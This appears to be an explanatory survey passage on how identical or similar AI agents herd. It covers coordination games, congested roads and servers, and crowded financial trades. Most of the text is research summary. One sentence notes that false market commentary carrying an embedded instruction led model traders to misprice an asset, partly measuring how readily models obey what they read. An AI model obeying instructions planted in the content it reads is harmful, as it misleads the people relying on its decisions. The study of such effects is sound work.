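Telling copies to choose at random does not reliably make them choose differently. Ezaki and colleagues added a sentence telling each agent to take part with probability one third, at random and independently of the others. With a shared identifier, 61% of GPT-6 Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous, compared with the 18% and 40% expected if the agents chose independently. Without an identifier, the instruction made GPT-6 Sol take part only 3% of the time, and Gemini never took part.

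Summaries of Gemini's reasoning in an earlier test without identifiers help explain this. They often contain the argument that identical agents with identical prompts would choose alike, so it was better for nobody to take part, with a loss of 1/9, than for everybody to take part, with a loss of 4/9. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* recommends similar reasoning for exact copies, but Gemini's version leaves out randomized strategies. If each of four copies had taken part with probability 5/18, the average loss would have been 0.053, less than half of 1/9.

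Copies with different information can also break a tie with a fixed rule, but the rule has to be right. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in which two players had to choose the same one of five levers but each saw the levers numbered in a different order. If both players kept moving to the lever the other had just chosen, they would swap places forever. The model correctly inferred that exactly one of them had to move. Its rule was that each player should start with lever 1, then move to the other player's lever if it had a higher number than their own, and otherwise stay. But if they started on different levers, each would see the other's lever as higher-numbered, so both would move.

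This rule fails whenever both players follow it and their first levers differ. Each player starts at its own number 1 and sees the other at a higher number, so both move. This swaps their places. Each then sees the other at number 1, so both stay and never meet. The players could have used their different numberings to act differently, but both used them in the same way. If each player had tossed a private coin to decide whether to move, there would have been a 50% chance each time that exactly one moved, and they would soon have met.

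The copies in Ezaki and colleagues' experiment applied the threshold rule most consistently when each received its own random number. In all 768 answers, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash took part exactly when this number was below one third. Copies that had both a private identifier and a shared one mostly used the private one, and their loss stayed near the independent level. So the models can act on private randomness when they have it, but they are bad at recognising whether a number is private. The prompts in these experiments gave them no way to check.

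The claim that copies act alike even when this hurts them therefore holds for many copies with the same information, but not all. GPT-6 Sol's copies chose almost independently when their prompts were identical and contained no identifier. Even the best results could be improved. A group of four with exactly one participant would have a loss of only 0.007, about an eighth of the loss from independent draws. To reach that, the copies would need to know how many of them there are and which one should take part.

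## How shared information moves a population of agents together

Copies that receive the same identifier tend to make the same choice. Operators can easily avoid handing out shared identifiers, but they have a much harder time avoiding giving every agent the same status page, price or traffic report. Long before language models existed, computer scientists found that a correct report of this kind can overload shared servers just by being slightly old.

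### Servers that were idle a moment ago

Mitzenmacher, in *How Useful is Old Information?* (2000), modelled a group of servers whose queue lengths appear on a bulletin board that updates at fixed intervals. Each new task joins a queue based on the lengths shown. Joining the shortest queue works best when the board is always current. When the board is even slightly old, this rule does worse than picking a server at random, especially if the servers are busy.

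Suppose 100 servers each finish one task per unit of time, and 90 tasks arrive per unit. The board updates every five units and now shows ten idle servers. Before the next update, 450 tasks arrive and join those ten queues, 45 to each. Each of the ten servers finishes about five tasks, so about 40 remain at each when the board updates. The other 90 servers have received no new tasks. The next arrivals then all join whichever queues look shortest. Mitzenmacher calls this herd behaviour. His example is a supermarket that announces the opening of aisle 7, which soon has the longest queue.

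Mitzenmacher found that the tasks in this model can all keep the same sensible rule, joining the shortest queue, if their information differs. The rule worked far better when each task saw the queues as they had been at its own random moment in the past than when every task saw them exactly T units late, although the information was equally old on average. Tasks that arrived together had different views of the servers, so they spread out. Looking up two servers at random and joining the shorter queue also worked well over a wide range of update intervals. When the information was very old, choosing a server purely at random worked even better.

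Diwan, Raghavan and Upfal (2026), in *Balanced allocation*, repeated this kind of test at the scale of a modern data centre, with 1,000 simulated queues at 95% of capacity. With current information, the average queue held 3.24 jobs if each new job compared two random queues and 2.11 if it compared four. When they delayed the information so much that about five new jobs per server arrived before it caught up, the order reversed, with 5.88 jobs for two comparisons and 7.42 for four. This happened because, when every job compares more queues, more jobs find and join the same queues that used to be empty. Both methods still did much better than random choice, which left about 19 jobs in the average queue. Old information can therefore be useful, provided that agents do not respond to it too strongly. Finding the best response is difficult, and according to *Randomized Routing to Remote Queues*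 (2025), Lipshutz posed it as an open problem in 2019.

### The two-road game

Unlike the tasks in these models, a language model can consider what other agents will do, which might prevent herding. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested this with 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini that commuted every day on one of two identical roads. If n of the N commuters take a road, the trip takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, which is just over 20 minutes on a nearly empty road, 60 with half the commuters, and 100 with all of them.

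Each prompt contained the rules, the agent's own road and travel time on the previous five days, and a daily traffic message. It also asked the agent to think about how the other drivers might react to the same information. The researchers tried four messages, with ten runs of 60 days for each:

| Daily message | Agents choosing the road that was emptier the day before | Agents changing road each day | Average travel time |
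|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 99% | 96 minutes |
| Both roads' travel times from the day before | 69% | 66% | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 54% | 71% | 64 minutes |
| The same tip with a warning | 4% | 7% | 95 minutes |

An even split would give 60 minutes, and 50 independent coin tosses would give 60.8.

Agents that received no message knew only their own travel times, but this was enough to synchronise them. In one run, 29 agents took the slower road on the second day and 21 took the faster one. All 29 then switched and 19 of the 21 stayed, which put 48 agents on the same road. From then on, nearly all the agents switched every day.

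The tip described one road as "currently less crowded", although this information came from the day before, like the information on Mitzenmacher's board. It still gave the best result of the four. The warning added one sentence saying that many drivers would probably see the same information and switch to that road, so it might become congested. About 96% of the agents then stayed on the more crowded road, day after day. With 47 agents on that road and three on the other, the trip on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. An agent that switched alone would be one of four on the emptier road and would arrive in 26.4 minutes, saving about 69 minutes. When the researchers continued the ten runs for another 40 days, all ten groups remained in this pattern.

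The warning kept away the drivers it had predicted would come. In one run, 89% of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. A stated reason may not reflect how the model made its choice, but these reasons fit the behaviour. Experience did little to correct that behaviour. In similar groups of 20, agents switched after only 3% of slow days, and those that had a fast day on the empty road always went back to the crowded one the next day.

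### Separating bias from variation

Travel time in this game rises for two reasons, which a short derivation separates. Let p be the share of commuters on Route A on a given day. Weighting each road's travel time by its share of commuters gives the average for that day:

T = p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 20 + 80[p² + (1 − p)²] = 60 + 160(p − ½)².

Let f be the share of commuters who choose whichever road was emptier the day before. This equals either p or 1 − p, and in both cases (f − ½)² = (p − ½)². The average of a squared deviation is the square of the average deviation plus the variance. Over many days, therefore,

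average T = 60 + 160(f̄ − ½)² + 160·Var(f),

where f̄ is the average of f. The middle term is the cost of a constant bias towards or away from the emptier road, and the last term is the cost of variation between days. The formula holds for any drivers, human or artificial, but it leaves out days that follow an exact tie, when neither road was emptier.

Two of the runs began with the same random allocation of agents to roads. In the run with the tip alone, f̄ was 0.540 and the variance was 0.0243. Bias added 160 × 0.04² = 0.3 minutes and variation added 160 × 0.0243 = 3.9 minutes, bringing the average to about 64 minutes. In the run with the warning, f̄ was 0.032 and the variance was 0.0008. Bias added 160 × 0.468² = 35 minutes and variation added 0.1 minutes, bringing the average to about 95 minutes.

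Because the bias is squared, rushing to the emptier road worsens the average as much as avoiding it does. This is why the agents that received no message had almost the same average as those that received the warning, although the first group changed roads every day and the second hardly ever did.

The warning caused the pile-up even though the agents' choices were almost uncorrelated, in the sense used in the variance formula for total demand. If 50 agents each took the emptier road independently with probability 0.032, the variance of f would be 0.032 × 0.968/50 = 0.0006, close to the observed 0.0008. The agents crowded together because each had the same strong preference. In the run with the tip alone, the variance was about five times what independent choices would produce, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.08. That run had much less congestion because its choices varied around an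 even split. An operator who measures only the correlation between agents under a fixed message could therefore miss the cause of the worse congestion.

### Small changes to the message

Adding the previous day's travel times to the tip raised the average from 64 minutes to 80, because 82% of the agents now chose the emptier road. Adding the same travel times to the warning lowered the average from 95 minutes to 86. One rephrased warning had the same effect as the original, while another lowered the average to 83.

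When 12 of the 50 agents received the warning and the others received only travel times, the average was about 64 minutes, compared with 71 when all received only travel times. Of the agents given only travel times, 69% chose the emptier road, compared with 4% of those given the warning, so agents should split almost evenly between the roads if about 30% are warned.

Habit alone did not keep the agents on the crowded road. When the researchers replaced the warning with travel times on day 31, at least 96% of the agents chose the road that had been nearly empty. That road became crowded, and the average travel time that day was between 94 and 100 minutes. Over the following days the swings shrank, and the average settled at about 70 minutes.

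### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play the game for 40 rounds, in twelve groups of 20. The six groups that saw travel times averaged 62.0 minutes, and the six that saw the tip with the warning averaged 61.8 minutes. Both averages are about what a group of 20 would get if everyone chose by coin toss.

Although the people split evenly as a group, some usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, and these habits were fairly stable from the first half of the game to the second. With the warning, 11 of 120 people chose the emptier road less than a tenth of the time, compared with 98 of 100 agents in groups of the same size. Such stable differences could keep a group near balance, like the regulars in the El Farol problem who always go to the bar, but the experiment does not prove that they did. Two differences in setup also weaken the comparison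 between people and agents. Only the agents were asked to think about other drivers' reactions, and the people earned a larger bonus for shorter trips.

Another 240 people shared the roads with agents, in groups of 20 that all received the warning:

| Group | People's average | Agents' average | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 people and 5 agents | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 10 people and 10 agents | 57 minutes | 67 minutes | 62 minutes |
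| 5 people and 15 agents | 44 minutes | 80 minutes | 71 minutes |

The agents kept avoiding the recommended road, and people learned to take it. In groups with 15 agents, people chose it 91% of the time. If all 15 agents take one road and all five people take the other, the agents need 20 + 80 × 15/20 = 80 minutes and the people need 40. So the people came close to the best anyone could do without changing the agents. They seem to have learned the pattern from their travel times, since their guesses about how many players were AI systems were often far off.

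Including people cut the group's average travel time well below the 96 minutes of agent-only groups, but the agents benefited less than the people did. If a real service worked this way, users who let an agent choose their route would travel longer than those who chose for themselves, and an operator who monitored only the average would miss this difference. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, partly because the researchers filled the groups that needed more people first instead of assigning people to group types at random.

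### Other models and more reasoning

The warning had a similar but smaller effect on other companies' models. Average travel time rose from 86 to 89 minutes with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 79 to 83 with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Neither model locked onto one road as GPT-5.4 mini did. However, both already tended to avoid the recommended road when they saw the tip alone, choosing it only about a quarter of the time. The warning therefore had less room to make travel times worse.

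Step-by-step reasoning helped one model and hurt another. In runs with the warning, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 70 minutes with a little reasoning and 75 with more, compared with about 92 without any. Its agents still avoided the recommended road, but no group locked onto the other one. The newer GPT-6 Luna did worse with reasoning. Without it, the model averaged 68 minutes with the tip and 78 with the warning. At its default reasoning setting, all ten groups locked onto one road, and the averages rose to 92 minutes with the tip and 90 with the warning. Even without the warning, its agents apparently expected a rush to the recommended road, since 88% of their stated reasons in one run with only the tip mentioned other drivers switching or crowding.

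### A recovered server and a shared success

The warning in the road game was an incorrect forecast, but correct information can also make agents crowd together, as in the two-server study by Ezaki and colleagues. In one version, 16 agents each had four rounds to complete one job. Server B again had room for two jobs a round. Server A was down for the first two rounds and then recovered its capacity of six. The status report was two rounds old, so it showed A as unavailable until the end.

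An agent first had to discover that A was working again. In one test, a program sent every agent to B for two rounds and then let the 12 that still had jobs choose for themselves. When the prompt didn't explain that A could recover, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna never chose A in 1,152 decisions. An agent that waited for the report to catch up would miss the deadline.

To see what happens after a discovery, the researchers let the program choose for one more round. It sent one of the 12 agents to A, which completed its job, and the other 11 to B, which completed two. The remaining nine agents then had one last attempt. In some groups, all nine saw a correct record that A had just completed a request, which gave each of them a good reason to choose A. If all nine did so, A completed six jobs and rejected three, while B's two places went unused. Sending seven requests to A and two to B would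 have completed eight.

An agent that expects a crowd at A should choose B, but if all nine reason this way, as in the El Farol problem, they all choose B and complete only two jobs. Without different information or roles, nine independent agents do best when each chooses A with probability 0.74, which completes 7.40 jobs on average. None of the five models tested reached that level after seeing the record, and four completed about six jobs.

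The record still helped some models a lot. It raised the average for GPT-6.1 Sol from 2.1 jobs to 6.0, because without it the agents hardly used A. GPT-6 Luna gained nothing. Without the record, 52% of its copies chose A and groups completed 6.3 jobs, while with it nearly all chose A and groups completed 6.0. When A recovered only half its capacity, the record lowered the average for Luna's groups from 4.7 jobs to 3.8. Telling the agents how many competitors they had did not stop the crowding either.

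The report on the previous round's requests had made copies of Luna swing between two working servers, but it was useful during the outage because it could show that a request to A had succeeded while the status report still listed A as down. Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 20% of deadlines with the request report and 74% without it. The same kind of shared report helped agents that lacked an important fact but hurt agents that only needed to divide up the work.

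### Describing the same state differently

The format of the status report also affected the agents' choices. Ezaki and colleagues presented the same delayed capacities in two reports. The first had a single time stamp, while the second gave each server its own time stamp and labelled the figures as delayed. When the prompt explained that A could recover, about 1% of the copies tried A after reading the first report, compared with 58% of Luna's copies and 99% of Haiku's after reading the second.

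An earlier experiment tested whether such differences in description can change what a whole group does. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, placed 17 agents on a circle. At each step, an agent read where the others were relative to itself and chose to move forward, stay or move back. Its position then changed according to

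new position = old position + ω + K × action,

where ω is a small fixed drift that differs between agents, the action is +1, 0 or −1, and K sets how far a chosen move takes the agent. Nothing in the prompt asked the agents to come together.

The researchers described the other agents' positions either with six summary numbers or with a histogram, which listed how many agents were in each of 24 sections of the circle. Two versions of the histogram labelled the sections differently. Across both positive values of K, groups of GPT-5.4 mini gathered at nearly the same point in all 12 runs with the summary and in none of the 24 with a histogram. At the larger value, groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 did the reverse, gathering in all 12 runs with a histogram and in none of the six with the summary. At the smaller value, Claude's groups gathered in two of six runs with one histogram and five of six with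 the other, but again in none with the summary.

A summary contains less information than a histogram, which could explain part of the difference. To test this, the researchers took 48 situations from the runs and showed each one to GPT-5.4 mini several times in every format. They measured how far the probabilities of the three actions moved, on a scale from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap. Repeating the same description moved them by 0.09 on average, while switching between the two histograms, which contained the same data, moved them by 0.29. In a further test, putting the summary's numbers in a table moved the probabilities by 0.15 on average, and adding irrelevant text moved them by 0.41.

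The researchers did not test the table or the irrelevant text in interacting groups, so it is unknown whether layout alone can make a group synchronise. The circle also has no capacity limit, and gathering at one point on it harms nobody, so the experiment is indirect evidence about overload. But it suggests that a software update that only rewrites a status page could change how thousands of agents move together.

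### Why the same model is not enough

In the two-road game, 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini either split almost evenly or crowded onto one road, depending on a single sentence. The model, the roads and the number of trips stayed the same. Using the same model is therefore not enough to cause a pile-up, and traffic volume cannot explain the difference here. A finding that a model is safe for a shared resource applies only to the messages tested.

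The same message can help one population of agents and harm another. Ezaki and colleagues also simulated simple learners that estimated each road's travel time from experience and usually chose the one that seemed faster. Publishing the previous day's travel times raised these learners' average travel time from 61 minutes to 91, because it gave them all the same reason to switch. Publishing the same information to GPT-5.4 mini agents lowered their average from 96 minutes to 71.

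People who read the same warning stayed near balance, so one reasonable reading of the results is that the warning did so much damage only because every copy responded to it alike. On this reading, sameness is a vulnerability that a particular message can turn into overload. The vulnerability requires only that agents respond alike, however, which different models can also do.

Nobody has tested a mixture of models in this game, but the travel-time formula gives a rough prediction. Suppose a population has equal numbers of GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and each model keeps the tendency it had on its own. With the warning, they would choose the emptier road 4%, 13% and 13% of the time, or 10% on average. That bias alone would make the average trip about 86 minutes, so mixing would help little. With the tip alone, they would choose the emptier road 54%, 26% and 24% of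 the time, and the bias would make the average trip only about 64 minutes. Variation between days would add some travel time in both cases, and the models might behave differently once they shared the roads.

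## Crowded trades: what happens when many investors hold the same positions

Investors in a financial market all see the same prices, and they change those prices when they trade on them. Investors have used shared formulas for decades, so there are long records of what happens when many parties interpret the same information in the same way.

The shared resource in a market is liquidity, the amount that investors can sell in a period without moving the price much. Only so many people are willing to buy near the current price at any moment, so a larger sale requires a lower price to attract more buyers. A crowded trade is a position held by so many investors that they cannot all sell at once without moving the price against themselves. It may look safe for years because the problem appears only when they try to sell together.

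### How one forced sale leads to another

Suppose a fund has $1 billion of its own money, borrows $7 billion and buys $8 billion of stocks. Its lenders let it hold stocks worth at most eight times its own money. If the stocks fall by 1%, they are worth $7.92 billion and the fund's own money shrinks to $0.92 billion. It may now hold only 8 × 0.92 = $7.36 billion, so it must sell $0.56 billion of stocks, seven times its loss. In general, a fund with assets A and leverage L (assets divided by its own money) must sell (L − 1)xA after prices fall by a fraction x.

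Suppose also that every $1 billion of sales lowers the price by 0.5%. The first sale then takes another 0.28% off the price, which forces a smaller sale, and so on. The outcome depends on how many funds of this kind own the same stocks:

| Funds holding the same stocks | Total fall in price | Loss of each fund's own money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 11% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 27% |
| 5 | 12% | 66% |

The initial 1% fall and each fund's borrowing are the same in every row. With the same total money, the funds lose much more when they all invest in one market. If the five funds had invested in five unrelated markets instead, a 1% fall in one market would have cost one fund 11% and the others nothing.

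The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out new buyers, who usually appear once prices have fallen far enough. Their timing matters a great deal, as events during one week in 2007 showed.

### The losses of August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, some of the most successful hedge funds in the United States suddenly lost large amounts of money. They were "quants", funds that choose trades with computer models. Most were market-neutral, meaning they balanced the stocks they bought with bets against others, so that a general rise or fall in the market should hardly affect them. Press reports put their losses for the month so far at 5% to 30%. David Viniar, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

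The funds kept their positions secret. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, therefore simulated a simple strategy of the same general type and looked at how it would have done that week. Each day the strategy buys stocks that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. (A short seller sells borrowed shares and profits if the price falls.) The weight of stock i in the portfolio is

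−(1/N) × (yesterday's return on stock i − yesterday's average return),

where N is the number of stocks. If the average stock rose by 1% yesterday, the strategy bets against a stock that rose by 3% and puts the same amount into one that fell by 1%.

The strategy makes money when prices bounce back from the previous day's moves. It usually profits, because it buys from investors who are in a hurry to sell and accept a slightly lower price. It loses when a large investor keeps selling the same stocks for days, because stocks that fell one day then fall again the next. Its losses are therefore a sign that someone is selling heavily.

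Before trading costs, the strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995 but only 0.15% in 2006, as more money went into similar opportunities. Funds could make up for thinner profits by borrowing. Khandani and Lo calculated that by 2006 a fund needed leverage of about 8:1 to match the strategy's 1998 return. By their definition, a fund leveraged 8:1 holds $100 million of purchases and $100 million of short sales for every $25 million of its own money.

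| Day in August 2007 | Strategy at ordinary 2:1 leverage | Strategy at 8:1 leverage | S&P 500 share index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

From Tuesday to Thursday, the fund with 8:1 leverage lost a quarter of its money. The loss was 7.6 standard deviations, based on the strategy's ordinary daily swings in 2006 and the assumption that each day's return is independent of the previous day's. Under that assumption, a loss this large should almost never happen. But the assumption fails when one day's losses make other funds sell the next day, a risk that can't be seen in data from calm years.

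The positions regained most of their losses on Friday. A fund that kept them all week lost about 5.5%, while one that halved them on Thursday night would have lost about 15%, because it caught only half of the rebound. Cutting risk after such losses was prudent for each manager, and lenders often insisted on it, but so many funds did it at the same time that Khandani and Lo call it "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous".

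### The evidence for a common sale

Khandani and Lo's unwind hypothesis is that at least one large market-neutral fund sold its positions quickly on 7 and 8 August, perhaps to raise cash after losses on American mortgages. The sale pushed down the stocks that similar funds owned and pushed up those they had bet against. Those funds then reduced their own positions, which caused further losses on the 9th.

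Several facts fit this account. The broad market rose on the first two days, so economic news can't explain the losses. Prices then recovered within a day, as one would expect after a rushed sale but not after bad news about the companies. The losses were also heaviest among mid-sized companies, which such funds had most reason to trade because large companies offered them little profit and the smallest were too hard to trade in bulk.

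The simulated stock strategy showed almost no effect in August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and forced sales nearly destroyed Long-Term Capital Management, a large hedge fund that traded mainly in bonds. By 2007, far more money was in such stock strategies, with more borrowing, and more firms owned both stocks and risky credit, so trouble in one could force sales in the other.

The funds arrived at similar positions without needing to copy one another. Their researchers studied the same price histories and found the same patterns. Many also used the same commercial software to measure risk, which steered them towards similar portfolios.

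Khandani and Lo tested the hypothesis on trading records in a follow-up paper, also titled *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* They ranked 1,500 large, medium and small companies by five measures that quants commonly use, such as a company's recent profits relative to its share price. A fund that trades on such a measure buys the stocks at one end of the ranking and bets against those at the other. If many of these funds were closing their positions, trading should have been unusually heavy at both ends, and it was. In early August the five rankings explained more than 10% of the differences in trading activity between stocks, whereas before July they had never explained as much as 5%.

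The follow-up identifies two bursts of selling, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August and from the opening until 1 p.m. on 6 August. It also adds a second cause: from 8 August, traders who normally stood ready to buy from hurried sellers seem to have withdrawn much of their money. Many of them were probably hedge funds themselves. The market's capacity to absorb sales therefore shrank just as more of it was needed, so a fixed price effect, such as the 0.5% in the example above, is too optimistic.

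All of this evidence is indirect, because Khandani and Lo had no access to any fund's positions, borrowing or dealings with its lenders. They could not say who sold first or whether the sale was forced. Several managers might have decided to take less risk without realising how many others owned the same stocks. In their first paper, they supposed that some insiders knew what had happened, but in the follow-up they doubted that even the people directly involved had seen the whole picture.

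### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

The funds in 2007 held the same positions, whereas many large investors in the crash of 1987 followed the same rule for selling. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of leading American companies fell by 22.6%, almost twice its worst single-day fall in the crash of 1929.

The rule was called portfolio insurance. A computer model calculated how much the investor should hold in stocks at each level of the market (Carlson, 2007, *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*). The model reduced the amount as prices fell and raised it as they recovered, to limit losses without giving up all the gains. Most managers carried out the strategy by selling futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because futures were cheaper to trade than hundreds of separate stocks.

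A pension fund with $100 million of stocks might sell a tenth of them whenever the market fell by 3%. A $10 million sale would not noticeably affect the market. But if investors with $60 billion followed the same rule, the same fall would trigger $6 billion of sales, pushing prices down far enough to trigger more. Fortune's *The Great Crash* (1987) put the value of stocks insured this way at perhaps $60 billion, up from about $15 billion two years earlier. A handful of managers ran the programmes. Stories.Finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a recollection by someone who worked on the official inquiry, gives a range of $60 billion to $90 billion and blames the firms for selling the idea to too many investors.

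The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) traced the first falls of the October 1987 crash to poor trade figures and a bill to end tax benefits for financing company takeovers. These events set off what it called "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" by portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds. On 19 October, three insurers sold just under $2 billion of stocks, and three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion. Only 3% of American shares changed hands over the whole decline, yet the market lost about $1 trillion in value. The Task Force concluded that investors had relied on an "illusion of liquidity". Each could have sold easily on an ordinary day, but the insurers' plans required far more buyers than the market could supply.

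A week before the crash, according to Carlson, the *Wall Street Journal* reported fears that portfolio insurance could turn a decline into a rout. By the weekend, the insurers had not yet made sales that their models required. Other traders knew this and sold first, to get out before prices fell further. Knowing that a trade is crowded may therefore make the selling worse.

Researchers still disagree about how much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash. *Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987* cites regulators' data in which portfolio insurance accounted for 12% to 24% of the selling in the main index futures. Other investors did most of the selling, though some of them sold because they expected portfolio insurers to sell. Carlson also blames exchanges' demands for more collateral, which drained cash from traders, and overloaded trading systems, which reported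 some trades more than an hour late. Investors who did not know whether their orders had gone through had another reason to stay out of the market.

On 5 August 2024 Japan's Nikkei 225 share index fell 12.4%, its worst day since October 1987, and the next day it rose 10.2%. The sharp fall and quick rebound resembled those of August 2007, but happened in a far more visible market. A sudden rise in the yen had caused losses for investors who had borrowed yen cheaply to buy assets elsewhere, and their sales probably deepened the fall. But crowding was not the only cause, because weak American employment figures and a rise in Japanese interest rates had also changed the outlook.

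### Why a trader cannot count the crowd

Stein (2009) argues in *Presidential Address* that investors often can't avoid crowded trades because, with many strategies, they have no way to know how many others are entering the same trade. Stein calls these strategies "unanchored" because they don't rest on an independent estimate of what an asset is worth.

An investor who thinks a share is worth $120 buys it at $100 and stops buying when the price reaches $120. If many others have had the same idea, the price gets there sooner, and latecomers can see from it that the opportunity is gone. An investor who buys whatever has risen over the past year has no set price at which to stop. When others do the same, the shares rise further and look even more attractive, and investors can't tell from the price whether they have found a good opportunity or joined a crowd.

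Stein's second point is that each trader chooses how much to borrow to suit themselves and ignores the effect that their forced sale would have on others. In the example at the start of this section, a fund that believed no other fund held its stocks would expect a 1% fall to cost it 11% of its money, and might reasonably accept that risk. If four other funds held the same stocks, it would lose 66%.

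Khandani and Lo add that funds could not easily agree to borrow less, because any fund that broke the agreement would report better returns than its rivals and attract their clients. Similarly, a computer that retries at once gains an advantage over those that wait. Restraint goes unrewarded in both cases, but funds also cannot see whether their rivals are holding back.

### When crowding corrects itself

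Some evidence suggests that crowding can also help markets. On ordinary days, funds that buy falling stocks and sell rising ones make prices steadier, and Khandani and Lo think the growth of these funds may have helped make US share prices less volatile in the years before 2007. The strategy's declining profits also meant that other investors paid less to trade quickly.

Crowding also tends to reduce itself. When too much money chases the same opportunity, returns fall and some investors leave, which improves returns for those who stay and later attracts new money. Economists study a simple model of this cycle called the minority game, where players win by being on the less popular side. Khandani and Lo compare the cycle to insurance against natural disasters, where competition drives premiums down until a disaster ruins the weakest insurers and premiums rise again.

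The recovery on 10 August partly supports this view. Buyers returned after three days, and the simulated strategy earned its usual profits again. Many investors who checked their funds only at the end of the month would have seen nothing alarming. But the recovery did little for funds that had already sold. Capital moves between strategies over months or years, while lenders can demand money within a day. The cycle can also correct itself through the losses one would want to avoid, as in the insurance comparison.

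Khandani and Lo also expected a quick recovery only where prices are public and trading is continuous. They suspected that a similar rush to sell assets that have no regular market would have caused larger losses and taken much longer to reverse.

### Language models as traders

Language models that trade could add to crowding by holding the same positions as each other or by misreading the same information at the same time. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested the second possibility in a simulated market.

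They divide each trader's action into two parts. The corrective part is the trader's average response to the gap between an asset's true value and its price, such as buying when a share worth $120 costs $100. Everything else the trader does is non-corrective. If these remaining actions have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between traders, the variance of their average over N traders is

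(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

This is the formula for the variance of total demand, rewritten for an average. Ross and colleagues call ρσ² the risk floor, because adding traders shrinks only the first term.

To estimate how correlated AI traders' actions are, researchers gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the price gap, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions. They asked each model five times per scenario, averaged the answers and removed the part that the price gap explained. For one model, what remained had a variance of 0.021, of which 0.010 would persist however many such traders were averaged together. This implies a correlation of nearly 0.5. Averaging ten of these traders would reduce the variance only to about 0.011, compared with 0.002 for ten independent traders.

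Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated. A pair's average capability, measured by two general tests unrelated to trading, accounted for about half of the variation in correlation among the 21 possible pairs. Once Ross and colleagues took capability into account, two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than two from different companies. If that holds more widely, buying models from several leading suppliers will do little to make traders independent, much as Ganesh and colleagues found for groups that review code or assess job applicants.

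The result is less certain than its statistics suggest. Each of the seven models appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs provide much less evidence than 21 independent ones would. Averaging five answers also removes much of the randomness in a model's choices, which makes models look more alike than they would in single trades. Non-corrective behaviour here covers any reaction to price trends or analysts' opinions, and Ross and colleagues acknowledge that it may include sensible responses, so two capable models may agree because both have understood the scenario.

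### Sound information and false information

Ross and colleagues then put language models into a market with a single asset. Its true value started at $100, rose to $120 after about a third of the 100 rounds and fell to $90 after two thirds. The traders saw an imperfect estimate of this value, and the price rose or fell with the balance of their orders. Some traders were language models, and the others bought and sold at random. Each market used copies of one model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite.

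The more language models there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. When they made up the whole market, the price was off by an average of $1.33 with Gemini, $1.69 with Haiku and $2.10 with Sonnet. Gemini did best because it placed the largest orders for a given gap between the price and the true value. The copies' agreement was useful here because they were right, so they corrected the price together.

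In the second experiment, every trader also read eight pieces of market commentary in each round. In one version the commentary was general and mixed, and the models still did better than random traders. In the other, all eight pieces claimed that the estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high and told traders to use a lower one. A trader who believed this when the asset was worth $120 would value it at $84 to $96, and would sell at $100 instead of buying.

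The models largely traded as if the false commentary were true. In markets made up entirely of language models, the average error reached five to seven times that of a market of random traders. Every order had moved the price in the right direction when the commentary was mixed, but when it was false, only 68% of orders did so for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, fell below the 50% expected by chance.

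The double result resembles the two-road game, in which the same agents split fairly evenly between the roads until one added sentence led them to crowd onto one. It is similarly limited as evidence about the effects of sameness, because any traders who trusted the commentary would have pushed the price the wrong way, whether they were copies of one model, different models or people. Ross and colleagues attribute most of this error to the shared information and predict that mixing models would not remove it, but they did not test a mixed market or compare the models with people. The commentary also contained an instruction, so the experiment partly measured how readily the models obey what they read.

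The simulation also lacks the loop of losses and forced sales that did the damage in 2007. Its traders had limited cash, but no lenders who could force them to sell after a loss. The study therefore supports the narrower claim that errors traders share do not average out, however many traders there are. It does not show that language models would cause a chain of forced sales. Its evidence on stability is mixed. Prices became more volatile as the share of language models rose, even when the commentary was harmless, but some of that movement was necessary for the price to follow jumps in value.

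### What financial authorities have warned about

Financial authorities have begun to consider whether similar AI models will make firms act alike. In December 2025, the scientific committee that advises the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors threats to the whole financial system, published a report on AI. Ross and colleagues cite it for the concern that firms using similar models for trading, risk management and other decisions may behave more alike, become harder to supervise and rely more on faulty outputs.

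That is a warning about what may happen as more firms adopt the models. Ross and colleagues give no example of real losses caused by similar language models, and they say that all their evidence comes from simulations. Their historical example is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when older trading programs helped to briefly wipe nearly $1 trillion off the value of American shares.

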